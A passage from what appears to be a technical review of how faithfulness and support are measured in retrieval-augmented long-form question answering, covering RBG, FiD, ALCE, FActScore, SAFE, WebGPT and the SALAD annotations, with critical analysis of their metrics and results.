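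The formula comes from *Get To The Point* (See, Liu and Manning, 2017), which introduced a news summariser designed to stop the generator from garbling facts. Without copying, the generator turned a Nigerian politician's promise to "thwart criminals" into one to "destabilize nigeria's economy". The summariser's copying scores change with each word it writes, depending on which part of the article the decoder is attending to, whereas RBG's evidence scores, as its paper defines them, stay the same throughout the answer. After RBG writes "nerve", its evidence score for "cells" is no higher than its score for repeating "nerve", so it relies on the decoder to put the words in order. Common words such as "the" also gain points from nearly every sentence. The scores therefore push the answer towards the evidence's vocabulary, which is a weaker constraint than making it state the same things.

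See and colleagues found that p_gen averaged only 0.17 when their system wrote summaries, and that the system copied 35% of its sentences whole. Su and colleagues do not report p_gen for RBG, so it is unclear how much of an answer is copied.

### Practice at recovering hidden words

BART's original pretraining hides parts of a text and trains the model to restore them from the surrounding words and from memory. Su and colleagues added a second round, *retrieval-augmented recovery*, in which the model also receives documents. They took a million Wikipedia sentences that each state at least one fact from a database, and used a word-matching search to retrieve other passages for each one, excluding the sentence itself. They then hid 30% of the words in each sentence and trained RBG to write out the full sentence.

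Read Before Generate would hide three of the ten words in "Charles Dow created the Dow Jones Industrial Average in 1896". If these were "created", "Industrial" and "1896", the model could predict the first two from the rest of the sentence, but it would probably need a passage for the year. Examples like this train a generator to consult its documents, which ELI5's training examples often discourage.

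The exercise is easier than answering a question because the search uses the complete sentence, including the words the model will have to recover. Passages found this way are more likely to contain the missing fact than passages found from a question. RBG then trained on ELI5 or MS MARCO, whose answers were not based on the retrieved Wikipedia paragraphs, so the last stage of training still had the old mismatch between answers and retrieved passages.

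### Word overlap and human judgements

Su and colleagues compared RBG with other fine-tuned systems. These are the ROUGE-L scores on the evaluation sets:

| System | Documents | ELI5 | MS MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| BART | None | 22.69 | 23.26 |
| BART with DPR | Three, joined into one text | 17.41 | 23.01 |
| FiD, using BART | Several, encoded separately | 25.70 | 24.64 |
| RBG | Ten, encoded separately and scored | 26.46 | 24.72 |

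FiD, which has neither the reader nor the extra pretraining, achieved most of RBG's gain over closed-book BART on both datasets. On MS MARCO, RBG beat FiD by only 0.08 points. Removing the reader lowered RBG's score from 24.72 to 24.66, and removing the extra pretraining lowered it to 24.65. Differences this small mean very little, especially since Su and colleagues used an eighth of the evaluation set to choose which version of each model to keep. RBG also lost its lead in the ELI5 ranking when *Optimizing Retrieval-augmented Reader Models via Token Elimination* (2023) took first place on ROUGE-L with a version of FiD that filters out some of the input.

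People saw much larger differences. Fifteen computer-science researchers and students rated answers to MS MARCO questions for factual correctness, relevance and fluency, each from 1 to 3. Each comparison used 50 questions, and three people rated every answer. The table gives the percentage that preferred each version, leaving out ties, and how much the raters agreed about correctness (0 means no better than chance).

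| Comparison | More correct | More relevant | More fluent | Agreement on correctness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RBG against FiD | 62 to 4 | 48 to 18 | 26 to 12 | 0.47 |
| With the reader against without | 45 to 25 | 57 to 17 | 35 to 15 | 0.06 |
| With the extra pretraining against without | 47 to 23 | 33 to 20 | 43 to 40 | 0.08 |

The result against FiD is convincing as a judgement of correctness, because raters preferred RBG by a wide margin and agreed with each other moderately well. RBG also won on relevance, which was meant to measure how much useful information an answer gives, so it probably did not avoid errors just by saying less.

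The evidence for the reader alone is weaker. An agreement of 0.06 means raters agreed on which particular answers were better hardly more often than chance. Their overall preference for the reader may still be real, since random disagreement alone would not favour one side. But we cannot tell from these ratings which answers the reader improved or what kind of error it prevented.

The raters also missed errors. In one of the paper's scoring examples, an answer got full marks for correctness even though it listed weight gain first among the symptoms of hyperthyroidism, an overactive thyroid, which usually causes weight loss. Another answer with full marks calls the municipality of Cabo de Hornos the capital of "the province of Puerto Williams", but Puerto Williams is a town and the capital of its province.

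### Correct answers and supported answers

For the correctness score, raters checked statements against Wikipedia, other web pages and the reference answer, but not against the ten documents that RBG had received. The score therefore measures factual accuracy rather than faithfulness to those documents.

Su and colleagues did present their second test as an estimate of faithfulness. They had the systems trained on MS MARCO write long answers to questions from Natural Questions and HotpotQA, where the reference answer is a short phrase. They then measured *short-answer recall*, the percentage of long answers that contain this phrase.

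| System | Natural Questions | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|
| T5, closed-book | 4.76 | 7.20 |
| BART, closed-book | 10.44 | 9.13 |
| BART with DPR | 16.37 | 11.57 |
| FiD | 43.93 | 22.94 |
| RBG | 43.93 | 23.36 |

The test barely favours RBG, which tied with FiD on Natural Questions and led by less than half a point on HotpotQA, where answering requires facts from more than one passage.

The measure is also a poor test of faithfulness. BART scored 10.44 without reading any documents, so some of the facts counted must come from the model's memory. The measure checks for only one phrase, so the rest of the paragraph could contain any number of unsupported claims. It can also reject a correct answer. One HotpotQA question asks which French ace flew the aircraft L'Oiseau Blanc, and the paper prints the reference answer as "Charles Eugène". RBG correctly named Charles Nungesser, whose middle name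 was Eugène, but its answer does not contain the reference phrase.

Human ratings of later models support this objection. *Evaluating Correctness and Faithfulness of Instruction-Following Models for Question Answering* (2023) compared automatic measures with people's judgements of answers from four models. The share of the reference answer's words that appeared in a response correlated fairly well with judgements of correctness (0.60). For faithfulness, the best simple word-matching measure was the share of the response's words that appear in the passage (0.50). The two measures can rank models in opposite orders. On Natural Questions, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 beat Google's Flan-T5 on the first (58.0 against 54.0) but was far behind on the second (65.5 against 94.0). In one of the paper's examples, GPT-3.5 is asked where the band One Direction is from. It gives the reference answer, London, but also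 mentions Mullingar, an Irish town. One member is from there, but that fact is not in the passage, and short-answer recall would not detect the addition. *Cite Pretrain* (2025) uses essentially the same recall measure and classes it under correctness.

In Su and colleagues' examples, the reader helped the system answer the question but did not prevent every error. When asked what "ABC" stands for in "liquor store", the system described liquor stores in general without the reader. With it, the system answered "Alcoholic Beverages Control", then copied a long phrase from one of its documents. When asked about the Dow Jones Industrial Average, the system without the reader called it an index of stock indexes. With the reader, it correctly described an index of 30 large companies but called it the "oldest" of the Dow averages. The document describes it as the second-oldest US market index, after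 the Dow Jones Transportation Average.

Su and colleagues suggest that the reader gave one sentence a high score, which weakened the others in the same document. RBG's copying method may also have contributed, because it applies a sentence's score to each word separately, and language models usually split a word like "second-oldest" into pieces. The score can then raise the probability of "oldest" without "second" before it, which could produce an unsupported claim made entirely of words from the evidence.

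Copying longer stretches of text reduces this risk. In *Copy-Paste to Mitigate Large Language Model Hallucinations*, Long, Wu and colleagues (2025) examined six models' answers to 839 questions, in which annotators had marked the words that the supplied text did not support. Models that copied more, and in longer runs, had fewer unsupported words, but the comparison covers only six models, which also differ in other ways. Long and colleagues then trained small models to prefer answers that reuse whole fragments of their documents. On a test where the documents contradict common knowledge, the trained models followed the documents 12 to 25 percentage points more often than competing methods. This makes them more faithful to their documents, but they would also repeat any mistakes in them.

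### How much depended on the documents

RBG's advantage over FiD grew as retrieval improved. Su and colleagues grouped the MS MARCO questions by the retriever's score for its top document, and separately by how many phrases the documents shared with the reference answer.

| MS MARCO questions | Number | FiD | RBG | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 6,980 | 24.64 | 24.72 | +0.08 |
| Retrieval score above 75 | 5,811 | 24.70 | 25.46 | +0.76 |
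| Retrieval score above 85 | 1,001 | 26.81 | 27.96 | +1.15 |
| Phrase overlap above 0.4 | 3,493 | 28.04 | 28.59 | +0.55 |
| Phrase overlap above 0.8 | 489 | 45.25 | 46.29 | +1.04 |

The trend with phrase overlap arises partly because a system that copies will score well on ROUGE-L whenever its documents already contain the reference's wording. The retrieval score does not have this problem.

These groups also imply a loss that the paper does not discuss. RBG gained 0.76 points over FiD on the 5,811 questions with a retrieval score above 75, but only 0.08 points over all 6,980, so it must have done worse than FiD on the other 1,169. Working back from the averages puts RBG at about 21.0 on those questions and FiD at about 24.3. The same calculation gives a smaller loss, of about 0.4 points, on the questions with a phrase overlap of 0.4 or less. ROUGE-L is a crude measure, but one would expect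 a system that relies more heavily on its documents to do worse than FiD when retrieval is poor.

This also affects the human result. Su and colleagues drew their 50 questions equally from five levels of phrase overlap. In the full set, only 7% had an overlap above 0.8. If that was the top level, it supplied 20% of the questions people judged. The 62% to 4% result therefore probably overstates RBG's advantage on a typical MS MARCO question.

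Su and colleagues repeated Krishna and colleagues' test of replacing the retrieved paragraphs with random ones from Wikipedia. RBG's ROUGE-L score on MS MARCO fell from 24.72 to 22.84, below the 23.26 that BART scored with no documents. In the earlier experiment, the scores had fallen by 0.22 and 0.06. The larger fall shows that RBG was using its documents, and that irrelevant ones made its answers worse.

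They ran this test only on MS MARCO, whose questions Wikipedia covers better than ELI5's. On ELI5, better retrieval barely changed RBG's ROUGE-L score, which was 26.35 over all questions and 26.38 on the 479 with a retrieval score above 80. On MS MARCO, the same comparison showed a rise from 24.72 to 26.53. The contrast with Krishna and colleagues' result may therefore be due more to the dataset than to the system. Testing FiD with random documents would have helped to separate these two explanations, since FiD has the same generator without the reader or the extra pretraining, but the paper does not report that test.

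The paper's best evidence that reading helps is its comparison of FiD with closed-book BART. They share an underlying model, and Su and colleagues fine-tuned both on MS MARCO. Reading documents raised the share of answers containing the right short phrase from 10.44% to 43.93% on Natural Questions and from 9.13% to 22.94% on HotpotQA. Joining three retrieved passages into one text raised it only to 16.37% and 11.57%, so the gain depended heavily on how many documents the generator received and how it processed them. Scoring the evidence first added almost nothing to FiD's short-answer recall, though it may have made the rest of the answer more accurate. Neither comparison measures the rate of unsupported claims, which would require checking each claim in the answers against the documents.

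## How support is scored, claim by claim

Checking a long answer by hand, one claim at a time, is slow and expensive. In *FActScore*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) paid freelancers about $4 to check one short biography against Wikipedia. Three methods from 2023 and 2024 give most of this work to language models, but they can score the same answer differently because they check it against different evidence. ALCE checks each sentence against the passages it cites, FActScore checks each claim against a source chosen in advance, and SAFE checks each claim by searching the web.

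### ALCE: does the cited passage support the sentence?

*Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations* (Gao, Yen and colleagues, 2023) introduced ALCE, a benchmark in which a system answers a question and cites up to three 100-word passages after each sentence. It has 1,000 questions from each of three datasets, including ELI5. An entailment model called TRUE, with 11 billion parameters, scores support. Its output, φ(passages, sentence), is 1 if the sentence follows from the passages and 0 if it does not.

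*Citation recall* for a sentence is 1 if the sentence has at least one citation and

φ(all its cited passages joined together, sentence) = 1

Otherwise it is 0. The recall of an answer is the average over its sentences.

*Citation precision* looks for citations that add nothing. A citation is irrelevant if both of these hold:

- φ(this passage alone, sentence) = 0
- φ(the sentence's other cited passages, sentence) = 1

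A citation scores 1 if its sentence has a recall of 1 and the citation is not irrelevant. Otherwise it scores 0, so every citation on an unsupported sentence scores 0. An answer's precision is the average score of its citations.

The second condition can wrongly count useful passages as irrelevant. Suppose a sentence states that jellyfish have nerve cells but no brain, and cites three passages. Passages A and B both mention the nerve cells, and only C mentions the missing brain. C supports the sentence when combined with either A or B, so A and B each count as irrelevant. Precision is one in three, although removing both A and B would leave the sentence unsupported. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that the rule wrongly penalises passages that support part of a sentence. TRUE outputs only yes or no, and ChatGPT did poorly when they used it to detect partial support.

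Neither score shows whether the generator used the cited passage when it wrote the sentence, which is a separate question.

### FActScore and SAFE: does a source support the claim?

Min and colleagues chose a smaller unit than the sentence. ChatGPT's sentences contained 4.4 pieces of information on average, and 40% of the sentences mixed supported and unsupported ones. FActScore therefore splits an answer into single claims and checks each one against a source. *OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source version, calls these steps generation and validation. The score of an answer is

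FActScore = claims that the source supports / all claims in the answer

A model's score is the average over only the prompts it answers. The formula gives every claim the same weight. It also assumes that nobody could dispute whether the source supports a claim, and that the source does not contradict itself. Min and colleagues used biographies and Wikipedia because this combination nearly meets these conditions.

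Wei and colleagues introduced SAFE in *Long-form factuality in large language models* (2024). It also splits the answer into claims, but it checks each one with a web search, and it adds a term for how much the answer covers. Wanner, Azzopardi and colleagues (2025), in *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others*, describe this term as a target, K, for the number of supported claims. If an answer has C claims and the search supports S of them, then

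precision = S / C

recall = S / K, up to a maximum of 1

### One answer, three results

Suppose a system has retrieved the two passages on jellyfish from the first section: passage 1, from the aquarium, on their nerve cells and lack of a brain, and passage 2, from the forum, with the false lifespan. The system writes three sentences:

- Jellyfish have no brain, but they have nerve cells that sense touch. (Cites passages 1 and 2.)
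- Most live for only a few hours. (Cites passage 2.)
- They are about 95% water and have no heart. (Cites passage 1.)

These sentences contain five claims. Suppose also that FActScore uses a short encyclopedia article that does not mention hearts, and that SAFE's searches find reliable pages.

| Claim | Supported by the cited passages? | By the encyclopedia article? | By a web search? |
|---|---|---|---|
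| Jellyfish have no brain. | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| They have nerve cells that sense touch. | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Most live for only a few hours. | Yes | No | No |
| They are about 95% water. | No | Yes | Yes |
| They have no heart. | No | No | Yes |

ALCE gives a citation recall of 67%, because the cited passages support the first two sentences but not the third. Citation precision is 50%, because two of the four citations don't count. The first sentence's citation of passage 2 is irrelevant, and the third sentence's citation is attached to an unsupported sentence.

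FActScore is 3/5, or 60%. Checking the five claims against the retrieved passages would also give 60%, but the false claim about lifespan would count as supported and the claim about water would not.

SAFE gives a precision of 4/5, or 80%. If K is 10, recall is 4/10, or 40%, and the harmonic mean of the two (the formula that ROUGE-L uses) is 53%. If K is 4, recall is 100% and the harmonic mean is 89%. The choice of K affects the score more than any single claim does. Jafari, Allan and Iyyer (2026) report in *Beyond Precision* that Wei and colleagues set K to the median number of claims that a group of models produced. Jafari and colleagues object that the target then depends on the models under test, when it should depend on the question and how much detail the user wants.

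### The first scores

The first models scored this way are long out of date, but their results show how the methods behave. Here are some of Gao and colleagues' figures.

| System | ASQA: citation recall | ASQA: citation precision | ELI5: citation recall | ELI5: citation precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, five passages | 73.6 | 72.5 | 51.1 | 50.0 |
| GPT-4, five passages | 68.5 | 75.6 | 44.0 | 50.1 |
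| LLaMA-13B, three passages | 10.6 | 15.4 | 3.1 | 5.3 |
| ChatGPT closed-book, citations added afterwards | 26.7 | 26.7 | 15.5 | 15.5 |

ASQA consists of ambiguous questions that Wikipedia can mostly answer. Answers to ELI5's questions are harder to support, and even ChatGPT, when given documents, left about half of its sentences without full support.

The last row is weaker evidence for reading first than it appears, because the test was uneven. After ChatGPT had answered from memory, a program attached the closest of 100 retrieved passages to each sentence. Many sentences were correct but resembled none of the passages. On ELI5, the answers from memory contained more of the points in the human replies, 18.6% against 12.0% with documents. So the documents made answers much easier to trace to a source but did not make them more complete.

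Min and colleagues' human annotators checked the claims in biographies of 183 people against Wikipedia. InstructGPT scored 42.5%, ChatGPT 58.3%, and Perplexity, which searches the web, 71.5%. Perplexity could have scored 100% by copying the right Wikipedia page, but it made errors. For example, it wrote that the fighter Glover Teixeira became an American citizen in November 2023, while the date on Wikipedia is November 2020. Its citations did not help to identify supported sentences, because 36.0% of supported sentences and 37.6% of unsupported sentences had one.

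Perplexity's 13-point lead over ChatGPT also depends on counting irrelevant claims against the score. Annotators marked 14.8% of Perplexity's claims as irrelevant to the person, often because it had copied unrelated search results. Leaving out irrelevant claims for both systems would raise Perplexity to about 85% and ChatGPT to about 65%, a lead of 21 points. Both leads compare two different products rather than one model with and without search.

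### How often the judges agree with people

Gao and colleagues had people check answers to 100 questions each from ASQA and ELI5. ALCE's judgements matched theirs 85.1% of the time for citation recall and 77.6% of the time for citation precision. When ALCE flagged a citation as irrelevant, the annotators disagreed about a third of the time, mostly because of the problem with partial support.

ALCE agreed with human raters more closely on average scores than on individual verdicts. For ChatGPT on ASQA, the raters measured a citation recall of 74.7 and ALCE measured 75.3. The gap widened when Gao and colleagues had ChatGPT write four answers to each question and kept the one with the highest ALCE recall. ALCE's score rose to 83.9, but the human score rose only to 79.3, about half as large a gain.

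FActScore's automatic version retrieves Wikipedia passages for each claim and asks a language model whether the claim is true. Min and colleagues report an error below two percentage points, but only by using different variants for different systems. The variant that came within 0.4 points for ChatGPT scored Perplexity at 61.6%, almost 10 points too low. It would have shrunk Perplexity's lead over ChatGPT from 13 points to 3, and a second variant, with ChatGPT as the judge, would have shrunk it to 7. The second variant judged individual claims more accurately, but most of its mistakes were in the same direction, while the first variant's tended to cancel out. A judge can therefore misjudge many claims and still get the average right for one system, but get it wrong for another system that makes different mistakes.

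### Annotated data and detectors

Developers need marked examples to test a judge, and the marks can be wrong too. RAGTruth is a widely used collection of answers and summaries in which annotators marked the words that the supplied text did not support. When two annotators later reviewed 408 of its samples independently, the number of marked spans rose from 86 to 865. A detector that found the missed spans would have been penalised for false alarms when scored against the original marks.

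Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RT4CHART*, re-annotated a larger part of the collection and built a detector that also points to its evidence. The detector splits an answer into claims and compares each with short, overlapping chunks of the retrieved text. It then checks each claim again against the whole text and labels it as entailed, contradicted or baseless. It flags the answer if any claim is contradicted or baseless.

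The second check matters when the evidence is spread across several chunks. In Yu and colleagues' example, an answer about a subscription service states that verified new users can extend their free trial once, by seven days. One sentence in the documents restricts the extension to the free trial, another requires new users to verify their identity, and a third gives the seven days. No chunk contains all three, so the first check finds no support, and only the second corrects that result.

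On the 408 reviewed samples, RT4CHART flagged 71.8% of the answers that contained a hallucination, and 84.5% of the answers it flagged did contain one. Its score combining these two measures was 0.776, against 0.424 for the best competing detector.

### A judge that saw only part of the evidence

A judge can also fail because of what its operators show it. *Single-Round Vector RAG vs an LLM-Compiled Wiki* (Cochran, 2026) compared two systems for answering 13 questions about 24 research papers. One retrieved passages from the papers, while the other browsed a wiki that a language model had compiled from them in advance. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 wrote the answers for both, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 judged whether each cited claim followed from the text it cited.

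| Share of cited claims judged supported | Retrieval | Wiki |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, first run | 18.9% | 40.2% |
| GPT-5.4, full passages | 53.8% | 41.5% |
| First human annotator and second, sample of 100 claims | 78% for both | 78% or 86%, depending on the annotator |

A scoring error in the first run made compiling a wiki appear to double the rate of support. The script had cut every passage to its first 1,500 characters. Retrieved passages were about 2,500 characters long and wiki excerpts about 430, so the cut affected 128 of the 132 cited claims from retrieval and none of the 241 from the wiki. With full passages, retrieval had the higher rate of support, and Cochran, who had proposed an explanation for the first result, withdrew it. The human sample did not establish an advantage for either system.

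Comparing the judge with two human annotators revealed the fault. The annotators agreed with each other on 94 of the 100 claims, but the judge's verdicts matched theirs on only 54 and 50 in its first run, and on 69 and 65 after the correction. Most of the remaining disagreements were over claims that people rated supported and the judge rated partly supported. Running the judge again would not have revealed the fault, because only 10% to 14% of its verdicts changed between runs.

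The HalluHard benchmark uses a judge that reads the full text of cited sources, which should prevent this mistake. Cochran's comparison has another weakness that reading the full text would not fix. Its judge checked the wiki's claims against wiki pages that a model had written, so a claim could count as supported even if the page misreported the paper.

### High scores for saying little

An answer that makes no claims has no unsupported claims. In *Not All Needles Are Found*, Ebrahimzadeh and Salili (2026) inserted made-up facts into long texts condensed from Balzac's novels and asked four models questions about the texts. Some questions tested whether the model found the inserted facts. Others tested whether it recognised that the text did not contain an answer, which Ebrahimzadeh and Salili called faithfulness. Half of the runs included the instruction "Don't make it up".

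One run clustered the facts around the middle of the longest text that ChatGPT-5-mini could take. With the instruction, the model's faithfulness score rose from 80% to 100%, but the share of facts it found fell from 60% to zero. The sample was tiny, but a much larger set of runs showed smaller changes in the same directions, with faithfulness rising from 74.1% to 89.8% and the share of facts found falling from 96.4% to 90.3%.

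FActScore has a related weakness, because it leaves out prompts that the model declines to answer. Suppose a model would get 90% of claims right for 60 well-known people and 40% right for 40 obscure ones. It would score 70% if it answered about everyone and 90% if it declined the obscure ones, even though none of its answers would be more accurate. ChatGPT declined 14.2% of Min and colleagues' prompts and InstructGPT only 0.5%, which probably accounts for some of the difference between their scores. Min and colleagues advise reporting the share of refusals and the number of claims along with the score.

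A system can earn a high support score by copying a source, just as it can by refusing to answer. Gao and colleagues returned the top retrieved passage as the whole answer, with a citation to itself, and got 99.4% for both citation recall and precision. Returning only the passage's first two sentences got 98.7%. Only ALCE's other measures penalize these tricks. The whole passage scored badly on fluency, and the two sentences contained only 18.9% of the expected short answers, compared with 40.4% for ChatGPT.

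### Missing facts and important facts

An answer can also make many supported claims but omit the most important one. Min and colleagues give the example of a biography of Mary I of England that correctly states that she lost her place in the line of succession, but doesn't explain how she regained it and became queen.

Wanner and colleagues tested how well precision detects a missing or incorrect key fact. They took answers to 6,733 questions and had GPT-4o make two altered copies of each, one without the most important fact and one with that fact changed. An answer about Geronimo's tribe, for example, began with "Sioux" instead of "Apache". On open-ended questions, removing the key fact moved FActScore only from 83.62 to 83.58. On questions with a single correct answer, removing it raised the score slightly, from 82.58 to 82.75. Changing the fact lowered the score for these questions only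 to 76.63, because the answers' many background claims were still correct.

Their remedy is to have a model label some claims as vital and score only those. On the single-answer questions, a changed fact then lowered precision from 72.81 to 48.73, and a missing fact lowered recall of the vital points from 52.44 to 27.45. The labels helped less with open-ended requests such as biographies, where it is unclear which fact matters most. GPT-4o made the alterations, assigned the labels and judged the claims, so the test partly measures how consistently one model rates importance.

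Jafari and colleagues keep all the facts but weight them. They retrieve documents for the question, extract a list of reference facts, and have a model rate each fact from 1 to 5 for relevance to the question and for salience, meaning how central it is to the topic. Then

importance = α × (relevance − 1)/4 + β × (salience − 1)/4

weighted recall = importance of the facts covered / importance of all the reference facts

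where α and β set the balance between the two ratings. Take three reference facts about jellyfish, with α and β both set to 1. "They have nerve cells but no brain" gets 5 for both ratings and an importance of 2. "The nerve cells form a net" gets 4 for both, or 1.5, and "they are about 95% water" gets 3 and 1, or 0.5. An answer with only the last two facts has an ordinary recall of 67% but a weighted recall of 2/4, or 50%.

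Using unweighted recall, Jafari and colleagues conclude that models are much better at precision than at recall. Their figures show this for biographies and one set of general prompts. But on LongFact, a set of prompts by Wei and colleagues, three of the six models had higher recall than precision. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, which made the most claims, had a precision of 28.6% and a recall of 44.4%. The measure also leaves out any fact the retriever misses, because its list of facts comes only from the retrieved documents.

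### When the judge's own search fails

FActScore and SAFE have to retrieve evidence for each claim, so they can fail in the same way as the systems they check. *Where Does Retrieval-Based Open-Ended Evaluation Fail?* (Huang, Dai and colleagues, 2026) tested this on long medical answers in which clinicians had marked the errors. The judging pipeline searched 30.3 million passages from medical papers and textbooks.

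With the best of four retrievers and GPT-5.4 as the judge, the pipeline refuted only 25.6% of the errors that the clinicians had found. When it also flagged claims with no evidence or conflicting evidence, it caught 55.8% of the errors, but more than half of its warnings were false alarms. The same pipeline refuted 81.4% of the false claims in SciFact, a set of short scientific claims written by experts.

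The retrieved passages were often on topic but of little use for judging the claim. Only 14.5% of the best retriever's passages met all five of Huang and colleagues' criteria, which include covering the right patients and directly confirming or denying the claim. For example, the claim may be that adults can take 400 mg of ibuprofen every six hours, while the passage gives a dose per kilogram of body weight. The judge then has to assume a weight and convert the units.

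The judge caught fewer errors (17.4%) when it searched Google instead, and letting GPT-5.4 reason for longer made no difference. Compared with a widely used medical retriever, the best retriever cut the share of claims with no evidence from 26% to 8% and raised the share judged supported from 65% to 78%, but the share of errors caught rose only from 19.8% to 25.6%. So in medicine, a high rate of support from an automatic judge is weak evidence that an answer is safe to follow.

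### What to ask of a reported rate

Two rates of support may not be comparable if the judges used different documents. ChatGPT scored 58.3% on Min and colleagues' biographies in 2023. In 2026, Jafari and colleagues used the same 183 people, and the best of their six newer models had a precision of 14.1%. This doesn't mean models had become four times worse, because Jafari and colleagues checked claims against the passages they had retrieved, which yielded about 11 facts per person, while Min and colleagues' annotators could search all of Wikipedia.

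The same answer can also get different scores depending on whether support is counted by claim or by sentence. If every sentence contains four claims and the source supports 90% of claims, independently of each other, it fully supports only about 66% of sentences.

The choice of judge also matters, as does whether anyone has compared its verdicts with people's on the same kind of answer. Cochran had GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro rate how well 26 whole answers were grounded in their sources. The correlation between their rankings was 0.04, so choosing the other judge could have changed which system appeared better.

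Finally, a support rate means little without the number of claims per answer and the number of questions the system declined. Two small models from 2023, Alpaca 7B and Vicuna 7B, both scored about 40% on biographies. But Alpaca made 17 claims per answer and Vicuna made 46, so an Alpaca biography had about 7 supported claims and 10 unsupported ones, while a Vicuna biography had about 18 supported and 27 unsupported.

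## The same model with different documents

In 2021, Krishna and colleagues replaced relevant documents with random ones, but nobody checked their system's answers sentence by sentence. In 2023, Chen, Xu and colleagues at the University of Texas at Austin checked newer models' answers this way in *Understanding Retrieval Augmentation for Long-Form Question Answering*. They gave one model several sets of documents and gave several models the same set. One of the models and many of the documents came from WebGPT, a system OpenAI built in 2021.

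### How WebGPT collected its quotations

In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) fine-tuned GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, to use a text-only web browser. At each step, the model receives the question, part of the current page and a summary of its past actions, and replies with one command. It can search Bing, click a link, scroll, find a phrase or quote a passage. The browser saves a quotation only if the words appear on the page, so the model cannot invent one. The browser also blocks Reddit, so the model cannot copy the forum's answers. When browsing ends, the model writes its answer from only the question and the saved quotations.

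The model first learned by imitating people, who used the same browser to answer about 6,000 questions. Then people compared about 21,500 pairs of answers, and a second model, the reward model, learned to predict their choices. It gives each answer a score r such that

P(people prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

An answer that scores one point higher than another has a 73% chance of being preferred. The best version of WebGPT made 64 attempts at each question, browsing anew each time, and kept the answer with the highest score. People preferred these answers to those from a single attempt 68% of the time.

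Nakano and colleagues told people to judge whether claims were supported, not whether they were true, because checking the truth of each claim would have been difficult and subjective. A claim counted as supported if a reliable reference backed it or if it was common knowledge. Unsupported information was the first thing to consider in the overall rating.

On ELI5, people preferred WebGPT's answers to those of the human demonstrators 56% of the time, and to the top Reddit answers 69% of the time. The effect on hallucination is less certain, because Nakano and colleagues did not test it directly, as people found subtle hallucinations hard to spot. They also warn that WebGPT's training rewards a model for picking references that look convincing, even if they misrepresent the evidence as a whole. Sources can also be wrong, and in one test on common misconceptions, WebGPT drew on an unreliable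 page and answered that the power of thought can make a wish come true.

### Three generators and four sets of documents

Chen and colleagues took 271 ELI5 questions for which OpenAI had published WebGPT's answers. For each question they compiled four sets of three or four passages, each about 100 words long:

- passages that the human demonstrators had quoted
- passages that WebGPT had quoted
- passages from Bing's top ten pages, picked by word matching
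- WebGPT's passages for another question, chosen at random

They gave these to GPT-3.5 (text-davinci-003) and to Alpaca, an open model with 7 billion parameters. OpenAI had not released WebGPT, so they could only use the published answers, which WebGPT had written from its own quotations.

For 100 of the questions, three annotators labelled each sentence of the answers as supported, partly supported or not supported, and the majority decided the label. They compared closed-book answers with WebGPT's passages. Their agreement was reasonably high (0.71). The resulting dataset, SALAD, has 3,857 labelled sentences.

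| Generator and passages | Sentences | Supported | Partly | Not supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT, its own passages | 649 | 95% | 2% | 3% |
| GPT-3.5, WebGPT's passages | 659 | 85% | 4% | 11% |
| Alpaca, WebGPT's passages | 545 | 61% | 7% | 32% |
| GPT-3.5, human-collected passages | 661 | 73% | 7% | 20% |
| GPT-3.5, closed-book | 896 | 22% | 8% | 70% |
| Alpaca, closed-book | 447 | 23% | 6% | 71% |

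GPT-3.5 wrote shorter answers when given documents, about 6.6 sentences instead of 9, but their length does not explain the rise in support. Supported sentences per answer rose from about 2.0 to 5.6, while unsupported ones fell from about 6.3 to 0.7.

In the first three rows, the share of unsupported sentences varies widely with the generator. Given the same passages, Alpaca's share was ten times WebGPT's. Chen and colleagues suggest that WebGPT did best because it was the only one of these models trained to answer from documents. This is plausible, but WebGPT also has 25 times as many parameters as Alpaca, and it had chosen the passages for its own answer. In addition, its published answers were probably the best of 64 attempts, as ranked by a model trained on judgements that gave priority to support.

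### Why 85% is not a rate of true sentences

The rise from 22% to 85% measures agreement with about 390 words of text per question, so a model that has read that text has an advantage. For example, one questioner asked how money gets from a buyer's pocket, through the stock market, to a company. A model given passages on shares wrote that you can buy shares from a broker. This is true, but that information was not in the passages, so the sentence counts as unsupported. Closed-book answers probably contain many sentences like this.

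It would be fairer to check both kinds of answer against passages that the model had not seen. Chen and colleagues did not present their results this way, but they did publish the figures needed. They used an entailment model, the same 11-billion-parameter one that ALCE relies on, to check every answer to the 271 questions against all four sets. These are the percentages of GPT-3.5's sentences that each set supported:

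| Passages that GPT-3.5 read | Supported by human-collected passages | By WebGPT's | By Bing's | By random ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.6 | 34.0 | 24.8 | 4.5 |
| Human-collected | 65.1 | 38.0 | 20.2 | 3.7 |
| WebGPT's | 31.4 | 73.5 | 20.2 | 3.9 |
| Bing's | 24.1 | 30.8 | 48.5 | 4.1 |
| Random | 26.1 | 33.5 | 23.1 | 5.2 |

Reading WebGPT's passages raised the answers' support from those same passages by almost 40 points. But it raised support from the human-collected passages by only about 4 points and lowered support from Bing's by almost 5. Similarly, reading the human-collected passages mainly raised support from those passages. So most of the gain in the annotators' table comes from checking answers against the text the model had just read.

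Reading may still have made the answers more accurate. WebGPT's passages supported only 37.2% of the sentences in answers that people had written from quotations they gathered themselves. GPT-3.5's 38.0% may therefore be close to the most that such a small set of passages can support in an answer based on other sources. Testing whether the answers are true would require checking them against a much larger body of text, such as the open web, which this study did not do.

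### How far the entailment model agreed with people

The entailment model also understated the effect of documents. By its estimate, support for GPT-3.5's answers rose from 34.0% without passages to 73.5% with WebGPT's passages, while the annotators' figure rose from 22% to 85%. The model was run on more questions than the annotators judged, which could explain some of the difference. Its method probably explains some too, since comparing each answer sentence with one document sentence at a time and keeping the best match can miss support spread over two sentences.

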